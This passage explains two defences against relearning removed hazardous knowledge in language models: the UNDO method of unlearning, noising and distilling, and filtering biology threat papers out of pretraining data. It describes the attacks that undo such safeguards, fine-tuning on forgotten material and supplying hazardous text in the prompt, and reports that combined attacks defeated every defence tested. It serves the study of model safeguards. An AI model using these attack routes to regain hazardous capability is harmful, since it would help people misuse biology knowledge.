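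Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial version called UNDO:

1. Unlearn with an existing method, which gives the weights W.
2. Damage the model by replacing W with (1 − α) · W + α · β · N, where N is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network.
3. Train the damaged model to match the outputs of the undamaged one, until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retain set or has seen the whole pretraining data once.

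With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the model keeps 40% of each weight and gains a little noise. A larger α damages the model more, so step 3 takes longer, but the resulting model is more resistant. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The attack trained the model on the forgotten material for up to 500 steps at several learning rates, and the comparison used the attacker's best result. UNDO needed 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining, which removes much of the reason for using approximate unlearning. It saves more on labelling, because a developer has to mark only about 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. Companies that already distil large models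 into smaller ones could unlearn first with little extra computation.

UNDO worked less well on hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied it with α = 0.25 to a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and tried seven kinds of retraining. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. This is plausible, but until someone tests it with a longer run, the strong results apply only to small models and to skills as broad as a language.

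### Filtering the data before training

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem of removal by keeping hazardous biology out of the training data. Their filter works in stages:

1. A language model reads the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget collection and lists their key terms.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total.
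3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to remove.

Several models with 6.9 billion parameters were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and one without. The filter used a word search to flag text and a classifier to select which flagged text to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training took. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search flagged.

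The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can usually undo other defences within a few hundred steps. They found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. But the unfiltered model was not very capable either, because they stopped training it once it answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

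Filtering protects only against knowledge stored in the weights. The filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, for example when a search tool supplied it. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text, helped in this case. But none of the defences tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

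Filtering adds little work if the developer has not yet trained the model, but otherwise it requires retraining from scratch. The filtered models are still useful to researchers as a close approximation of the control that tests on WMDP have lacked. O'Brien and colleagues released them together with the unfiltered model, so a researcher could make the unfiltered model unlearn hazardous biology and compare it with a filtered one. The comparison would be inexact because the filter also removes some harmless biology, and other documents replace what it removes.
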